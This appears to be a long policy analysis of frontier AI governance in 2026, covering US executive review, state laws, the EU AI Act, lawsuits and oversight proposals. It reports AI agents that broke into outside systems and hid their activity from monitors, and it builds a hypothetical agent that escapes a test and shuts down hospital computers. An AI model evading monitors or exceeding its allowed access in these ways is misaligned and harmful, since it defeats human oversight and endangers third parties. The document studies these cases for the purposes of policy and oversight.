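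Whether the practice has become permanent depends on the framework that the order called for, which the administration has kept secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and also asked for records identifying its legal authority. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Five senators had asked in August what standards justify restricting a model, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

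The comparison with a familiar licence shows what is missing.

| | A driving licence | Frontier models in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Anyone who drives on public roads | Nobody by law; the NSA decides which models count for the voluntary review |
| When it comes | Before driving | Before the wide release of GPT-5.6, but after the release of Fable 5 |
| The standard | A published test | Classified tests and a secret framework |
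| After a refusal | The examiner explains the faults, and the driver can try again | Private talks with officials |
| Appeal | A court or an official body | None under the order, which creates no enforceable rights |

"De facto licensing" therefore describes the government's power in June accurately, but the term also implies protections that developers did not have. Under a licensing law, an applicant can read the standard, meet it and challenge an unfair refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June ban "the worst version" of a licensing system for this reason, although it accepted that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight.

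Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers. But Tech Policy Press suggests officials could keep those tests classified and still publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they are under review.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September the administration took a much softer approach. On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

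1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the others, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

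The accord is broader than the June order because it covers training as well as release. Its first layer also addresses the sort of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But it creates no regulatory requirements, sets no penalties and names no regulator. The companies will meet regularly to write the detailed standards themselves. The nearest thing to a power to halt a model is a board committee's duty to see that the company fixes problems, and the company's own directors sit on that committee.

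Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu also mentions a same-day New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the kind of internal team the accord recommends could find a problem and still fail to get anyone to act.

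*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories already followed several of these practices. OpenAI has since cited its November pilots with outside evaluators as meeting its commitments under the accord. Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and would soon name an "AI czar". Neither the committee nor the czar would give the accord legal force, though according to its text the government may eventually turn the measures into law.

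### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that can punish a developer at its discretion can do so for reasons other than safety. Early in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

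Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (HSF Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Because the designations rest on different laws, a company can defeat one in court and remain subject to the other.

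The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or disable a system during an operation. But a developer needs the same ability to correct or stop a model that misbehaves. If a company can lose military contracts for keeping that ability, the ruling gives developers a reason to surrender some control over the models whose failure might do the most harm.

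The dispute also made the June export ban harder to interpret. Transformer couldn't tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests the security concern was at least partly genuine, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. Even so, some federal agencies regained access to Mythos in late June while the Pentagon was still treating Anthropic as a threat. The letter gave so little detail that it could have come from an official who wanted to punish Anthropic or from one who feared a cyberattack.

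### How discretionary power performs on the seven tests

The administration justifies its approach by arguing that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation, but that a few models are so powerful that officials must be sure of their safeguards. Discretion lets it leave most models alone and act quickly on the exceptions. This is a serious argument, and the government clearly passes the test of *speed*. Anthropic's models were off the market three days after their release, whereas METR's disagreement with Anthropic about its July models took sixteen weeks to become public.

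It also passes the test of *authority* for models that run on a company's own or rented servers, though a court might disagree. A named official stopped two running systems. No outside evaluator has done that at a frontier developer, and as far as anyone knows, no safety committee has either. The power is weaker elsewhere, since none of the acts of 2026 halted a training run and an export ban can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

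Officials are *independent* in the sense that their pay and jobs don't depend on the developers, but the government is also a major customer and, in Anthropic's case, an opponent in court. It is harder to judge how good the government's *information* is. Agencies tested Fable's safeguards for weeks before the release, but the government acted on a report it received from Amazon afterward.

*Accountability* is the clearest failure. Lutnick signed the letter, but Anthropic received no detailed reasons and the public can't read the framework. Courts can review the government's decisions, but slowly. The appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation about seven months after the dispute began, while the export ban lasted 18 days. Conner gives the hypothetical example of officials abusing such secrecy before an election by naming one party's national committee a "trusted partner" with early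 access to the newest model and leaving out the other's.

*Durability* is doubtful because the next president, or the same one after a change of mind, can reverse everything. Joe Biden's main executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In 2026 the Trump administration went from rejecting licensing to approving individual models within a month, and by September it was telling companies to police themselves.

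*Legitimacy* is doubtful too, although there is more agreement than the disputes suggest. Anthropic, which lost most from the June ban, said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos as this one did. He wants Congress to grant the power but require disclosure, let courts review the decision and keep the right to overrule it. Those conditions would slow the government somewhat, but only if officials had to meet them before acting. Congress could let officials halt a model at once, and require them to publish their reasons and defend the decision in court within days.

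## What do laws already require of frontier developers?

Congress has not passed the statute that Conner and Anthropic ask for, but two states and the European Union already have laws that set public standards for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the part of the AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models.

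All three laws mainly make developers write down how they handle risk and report what goes wrong. Only the Commission can order a model off the market, and none gives a regulator clear power to halt a training run.

### The three laws side by side

The two state laws are very similar. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one that follows the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) almost word for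 word. It drops the ban on deploying dangerous models. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it also drops outside audits and whistleblower protection, and reduces the fines.

The European rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, fills in the details. Signing it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply, but those that decline, as Meta did in 2025, have to show it some other way. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the whole Act.

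| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties need over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models trained with over 10^25 operations, and of others the Commission designates |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | A summary of the training data |
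| What regulators see in private | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule; also a statement of ownership | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; under the code, the safety framework and a risk report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
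| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the Act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission, through its AI Office |
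| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

The most important duty in both states is that a large developer must comply with its own safety framework. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. If a company writes that it will pause any model that crosses a certain threshold and then doesn't, the attorney general can sue it. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework, with 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. A developer could therefore drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient and not tell the public until a month later.

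Both states partly close the gap that Kwon and Casper found in rules for internal use. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers, and regulators receive regular summaries. Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so the public doesn't receive them. To protect trade secrets or security, developers may also redact what they publish. As at Anthropic and OpenAI, they must describe what they removed as far as they safely can, and they must keep the full version for five years.

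California's whistleblower rules strongly protect the people they cover. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this special protection covers only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect an engineer who tells an outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo, about a suppressed warning.

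California's Department of Technology must review the law's definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027, in case the computing threshold becomes outdated. It can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems were due to begin. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the law rolled back nothing already in force, so the many news reports that called it a delay to the AI Act were misleading.

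The Omnibus postponed two sets of deadlines. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, have 16 more months, until December 2, 2027. AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, has 12 more months, until August 2, 2028. The Omnibus also banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gave the AI Office a larger part in enforcement. Another law firm, Cobalt, stresses that the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine, still began on August 2.

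The dates for the rules on general-purpose models also didn't change, so the postponement mostly affects businesses that build and use AI for particular purposes, and frontier developers gained little from it. But it shows how easily a legislature can move a deadline once the companies that must meet it say they aren't ready.

### How the Commission has used its powers

From August 2, 2026, the Commission could evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began by requesting information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to August 24. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives September 1 and says that more than 30 companies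 received them. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported the requests in August.

The Commission's language became sharper in September. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, told reporters it was high time for the companies "to get their house in order" and said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

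In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and the three outside organisations whose systems Anthropic's model had entered. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, probably because it focuses on models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI's agents ran on experimental versions that nobody could buy.

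The Commission has announced no fine, restriction or recall. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in late November to back full enforcement. Four months is not long for a new regulator, which should collect evidence before it fines a company. Still, the US Commerce Department got Fable 5 switched off in three days. The Commission has a much clearer legal power to remove a model but has not yet shown how quickly it could use that power.

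### One incident under three laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer in San Francisco discover that an agent has escaped from an internal test. It runs on a model the company already sells in New York and Europe, but with the safeguards removed. It has hidden its activity from the company's monitors and shut down the computers of a hospital group in Buffalo and Dublin. One patient in each city has died. The company has signed the European code.

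| Deadline | Who must hear from the company | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | The police or another suitable authority, if more lives are in imminent danger | California and New York |
| Wednesday, March 3 | The EU's AI Office, if the disruption to the hospitals is serious and irreversible | Code of practice |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
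| Thursday, March 11 | The AI Office, because of the death in Dublin | Code of practice |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

None of these rules requires the company to tell the public. California will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary for January 1, 2027, so this incident could not appear until the second, in January 2028.

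By March 16 all three regulators would know what had happened, and the company could still be running the model. California's emergency office can review the report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it can't order anyone to stop running the model. The attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53 if the company reported late, misled the public or broke its own framework. If it did none of these things, SB 53 imposes no penalty for the deaths, though the families could sue under ordinary law.

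New York's Act has a filing requirement that resembles a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Act does not authorize the office to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a very small sum for a frontier developer.

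If the Commission found a serious risk, it could also require the company to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. That would protect the hospital in Dublin from the company's customers, but it might not stop the test in San Francisco, where the agent came from.

The real incident of July 2026 fits the state definitions less neatly than this invented one. A "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, an injury, or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The one exception is a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did hide some of what they were doing, but the company could dispute whether this increased the risk "materially". According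 to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the AI Act.

New York's deadline is better designed for a case like this because it is shorter and can start earlier. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until July. California's wording gives a company more time to report if it fails to understand its own evidence, while New York's gives it a reason to investigate at once.

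### California's suit against OpenAI

California didn't need a new AI law to sue OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who a year earlier had conditionally agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring, filed suit against both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public by promising that it had strong safeguards. OpenAI learned of an attack only days after it happened, when Hugging Face told the company. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

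The title page cites two laws that long predate frontier AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It covers practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter in the case. The other is the law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against anything, such as a factory that pollutes a river, that interferes with rights the whole public shares. Whether careless testing of AI agents is a nuisance in this sense is a new question for the courts.

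Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking repayment of the money others lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. They would be far larger if it counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading promise. Either way, the court order is probably the most important part of the suit.

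OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into other people's systems. But it is no defence against the charge of deception, because a company can mislead the public about how well it controls a problem even when its rivals have the same problem.

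The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta's office had announced a formal investigation, and the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state with the power to demand documents had trouble finding out what happened inside a frontier developer.

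Four advocacy groups filed a broader case four days before California sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and argues that none of them has a realistic plan for preventing further harm. It relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves have lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to, so these groups may find it harder to get their case heard.

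### Suing after harm and approving in advance

Lawsuits have some advantages over permits. California's laws against deception and nuisance cover conduct that no legislator foresaw, such as a swarm of agents attacking a software platform. Companies that cause no harm can operate without waiting for official approval. Courts can order changes that prevent the next incident, and the prospect of paying for damage gives every developer a reason to be careful.

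That incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because no company can pay more than it has. The advocacy groups' complaint quotes a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that would go bankrupt after causing $500 billion in damage has no further financial reason to avoid causing $5 trillion. Money also can't remedy an irreversible loss of control.

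Prior approval also makes the company bear the consequences of missing evidence. In a lawsuit the state has to prove its case, so a company gains time by answering slowly. Under an approval system the company has to show that its model is safe enough, so answering slowly delays its own product. In drug regulation, for example, a manufacturer that loses its trial data can't sell the drug, whereas a patient who sues after an injury has to find evidence that the manufacturer holds.

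Requiring a regulator's approval has drawbacks too. A cautious regulator may keep useful models from people who need them, and nobody will see the benefits those people missed. Approval also depends on tests that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would do this. To prevent the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator would have had to approve OpenAI's internal tests as well as its releases, deciding in advance what an agent may connect to and who watches it. That is more intrusive than anything in the three statutes, though laboratories that handle dangerous viruses already accept rules of this kind.

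### One national rule, or many?

Attempts to override state AI laws began before SB 53 existed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter of protest from 36 state attorneys general, and Congress left the provision out. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state's statute. As of early December 2026, SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act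 is due to begin on schedule.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI to replace state laws. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill sets penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so the penalty for a single violation could exceed California's maximum on the fifth day. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

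Those who want a single national rule argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different ones, and that a patchwork would slow American developers while Chinese ones catch up. The federal government can also run classified tests and negotiate with other countries, which states can't. State rules also raise a question of legitimacy, because California's affect how companies build models for the whole country, but voters in other states don't elect the legislators who wrote them.

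The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. New York copied California's definitions, and a developer that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours will meet both deadlines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York, the only state to follow so far, has used it as one. SB 53 also prevents a patchwork within California by overriding any city or county rules on the same subject.

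The best argument for state rules is that they already impose the only binding duties in the United States to report incidents like the one in Buffalo. Both statutes would give way to a federal one, and both let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule once state officials have recognised it. A national law that set a minimum standard and allowed states to go further would therefore cause little conflict. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove those reporting duties and leave the rest to the kind of discretion officials used in June.

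If Congress overrode only state laws about AI, suits like Bonta's might survive, because he relies on laws that apply to every business in California. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT, according to Boone. If Congress also barred states from using their general laws against frontier developers, companies would lose a reason to be careful that predates AI laws.

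## How could company governance and public oversight be combined?

A frontier developer's staff usually notice problems first, but the company loses money if it stops work. A government can order it to stop but relies on the company to report problems. Several proposals try to combine the company's knowledge with an outsider's authority. They differ mainly in who can order a stop and whether the company may choose its own overseer.

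### A supervisor inside each company

Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with the promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Amodei compares such evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor has three things they lack. It does not depend on the bank for its pay, it can escalate a concern by steps that everyone knows beforehand, and at the last step it can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. The proposed supervisor would work like this:

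1. Every participating company pays into a common fund. An independent body runs the fund and pays a team inside each company.
2. The team has an employee's access. It also reads the full record of each important decision, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided.
3. A concern goes to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
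4. One person can halt three things: the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing power, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). That person does not report to the chief executive, and the company cannot dismiss them.
5. An emergency stop is short unless the independent body extends it. The company can appeal quickly, and every override goes on the public record with a name and a reason.

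The independent body is the least developed part. It has to run the fund, settle disputes and extend stops, but the only detailed sketch of it describes a much smaller group of five to seven people who read companies' public answers about who holds control and say whether those are real answers. The sketch expressly rules out a regulator or an evaluator of models, so the stronger body would still have to be designed. The sketch also limits each contributor to 20% of the money, so the fund needs at least five contributors. Big investors may contribute as well as AI companies, but they too have a financial stake in the next release.

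Banking suggests that such a system can start without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, where banks settled what they owed one another, examined its members when rumours spread. It published its findings and suspended or expelled members that failed the examination. Statutory supervision came later. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needs other banks to accept its payments. AI developers don't need one another in that way, but they need computing power, insurance and investors. Rosenbacke and colleagues want those suppliers to insist on supervision as a condition of doing business. Some are poorly placed to do so. Google, for instance, funds Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it.

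Credit Suisse is the opposing precedent. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, used many of its powers over the bank but never the strongest, and after the collapse it said that its powers needed strengthening too. Supervisors have an incentive not to act, because people notice a needless stop but don't notice an ignored warning unless disaster follows. The proposal therefore requires the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. This seems right, though the review only helps if it happens before a collapse.

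### The two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to publish two numbers for every new generation of its models. *Time to build* is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review that the independent body defined in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

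Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and one team needs five months to review each. The first model is ready in month 3, and the team finishes reviewing it in month 8. After two years the company has built eight models and the team has reviewed four. The latest review, which ends in month 23, covers the model finished in month 12.

Hiring a second team clears the backlog, but each review still ends two months after the company has finished the next model. These figures are invented, but five months isn't absurd for a full review, given that METR needed eleven weeks to answer a single question about Anthropic.

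Comparing the two numbers shows only whether checking is keeping up with building, and nothing special happens when they are equal. Neither number measures safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality and a company can build slowly and still be careless.

"Review debt" matters more. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term for questions about one model that remain open when the company trains or releases the next. They want each company to state in advance what it must finish before the next big step. A company might promise, for example, not to start another large training run until reviewers have explained every case in which the last model got around its limits.

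A company under pressure will find ways to improve its numbers. It can start timing the building work late, or press for a review so narrow that it always ends on time. The supervisor should therefore time both the building and the review, and keep the raw logs. Until there is a supervisor, the company would do its own timing and say so, which makes the numbers weak evidence at the stage when they are easiest to introduce. Publishing them could also push reviewers to hurry, because a quick review looks competent.

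### Regulatory markets

A government could instead let private firms regulate AI developers and make the developers pay for it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes this because governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and because leaving the details to industry standards lets engineers settle questions that belong to voters, such as what counts as discrimination in hiring. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, a developer that would have to buy this oversight.

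1. The government sets an outcome that it wants, as a number or as a principle.
2. It licenses private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one, and can switch.
4. The regulator writes rules, monitors the developer and penalises violations. Its authority comes from the contract and from the government.
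5. The government audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A public expert group would license firms that attack models to find weaknesses, and would judge whether each firm's methods justify "high confidence" that a model won't help someone do this. The firms would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since they must all achieve the same outcome.

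The main attraction is that a guaranteed market would give investors a reason to fund tools for overseeing AI. Companies now spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on these tools. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so that a developer could satisfy all of them through one set of checks while each country kept its own standard.

Licensing private regulators works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. A government can count self-driving car accidents and see which regulator's clients crash too often. Catastrophes don't allow this comparison, because good and bad regulators will all have a record of zero until the first catastrophe happens. For the worst risks, the government has to base licences on experts' opinions of regulators' methods, so it needs much of the expertise it was trying to get from private regulators.

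The market would also be very small. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly sustain competing regulators. Even if six developers shared three regulators equally, each regulator would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. A developer could therefore discourage an expensive demand without explicitly threatening to leave. The government could threaten to revoke a lax regulator's licence, but might hesitate to do so when there were only three regulators.

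How the government rewards or punishes regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a population of regulators and a population of AI companies, with one government setting the regulators' incentives. It warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies will adapt to how closely regulators look. It recommends rewarding regulators routinely and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught, which requires the government to find out what they missed.

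The US aviation regulator let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that someone other than the manufacturer must do the checking. Hadfield and Clark stress that the regulator's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes.

Their reading poses the bigger problem for a regulatory market, because replacing Boeing's own checkers with an independent firm would not have been enough if nobody in government had the money to check the firm. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as another such failure. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them.

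### Verification that counts in court

California has passed SB 813, a voluntary scheme related to this idea. Early versions of the bill were much more favourable to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes one that gave developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by an AI model if a private organisation had certified the model. Another, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning that a court would have assumed the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

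The law that the governor signed on September 9, 2026 contains neither. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it works as follows:

1. By January 1, 2028, a state agency develops criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.
2. A developer may hire one but never has to.
3. The developer may pay the auditor at market rates, so long as the payment does not depend on the result.
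4. If somebody later sues over harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.
5. The auditor reports to the state each year on its methods and on changes to its funding, and the agency sets procedures for suspending or ending its status.

Dropping the immunity was wise, because it would have let an auditing firm that the developer had probably paid decide whether an injured person could sue. But without it, developers have little incentive to be audited. An audit costs money and may turn up faults that a plaintiff can later use, and in return the developer gets only evidence that might persuade a jury. Developers may have a better reason to take part if customers such as hospitals and schools come to prefer audited products.

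Arthur Andersen's fate shows why the payment rule is too weak. Enron paid the accounting firm millions, Andersen signed off on Enron's books, and both firms collapsed. An auditor can feel pressure just from wanting to keep a client for the next year, even without a bonus for a favourable result. A pooled fund, like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would remove much of this pressure, and California could have required one.

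Other legislatures are trying versions of the same model, encouraged by Fathom, an advocacy organisation. Virginia ordered a study of it in April (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to another Fathom announcement. In Ohio, a witness told legislators that a draft bill would bring back the presumption in the developer's favour, Citizen Portal reports.

Unlike California's law, a federal draft from June 2026 would combine inside knowledge of AI models with a power to stop them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would oversee frontier models continuously. If a model posed an imminent threat, the verifier would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

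Two of the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then backed a bill with independent audits and incident reporting, introduced on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another House bill, reported the same day, would let the government itself shut down or restrict risky models instead of relying on the verifier (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Congress has not passed either bill.

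### Regulating the company instead of the model

All these designs have to define whom they cover. Most AI laws start from the model, often from the computing power used to train it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for instead regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models. A law would identify these companies by a feature of the business, such as how much they spend on AI research and development.

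A legislature would set the spending threshold, and any company above it would have duties covering its whole operation, including its security and how it uses models internally. A regulator would examine the company's conduct as well as its products. A bank supervisor similarly examines how a bank manages risk rather than approving each loan.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for regulating AI companies themselves, because lawyers dispute whether Europe's model-based rules cover OpenAI's internal tests. A duty on OpenAI as a company to contain whatever it tests would leave much less to dispute. It would also still apply if companies changed how they train models.

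California's SB 53 already bases its heaviest duties on a developer's revenue as well as on computing power. Spending is a better measure than revenue for setting these duties, since a laboratory can spend billions on research before it sells anything.

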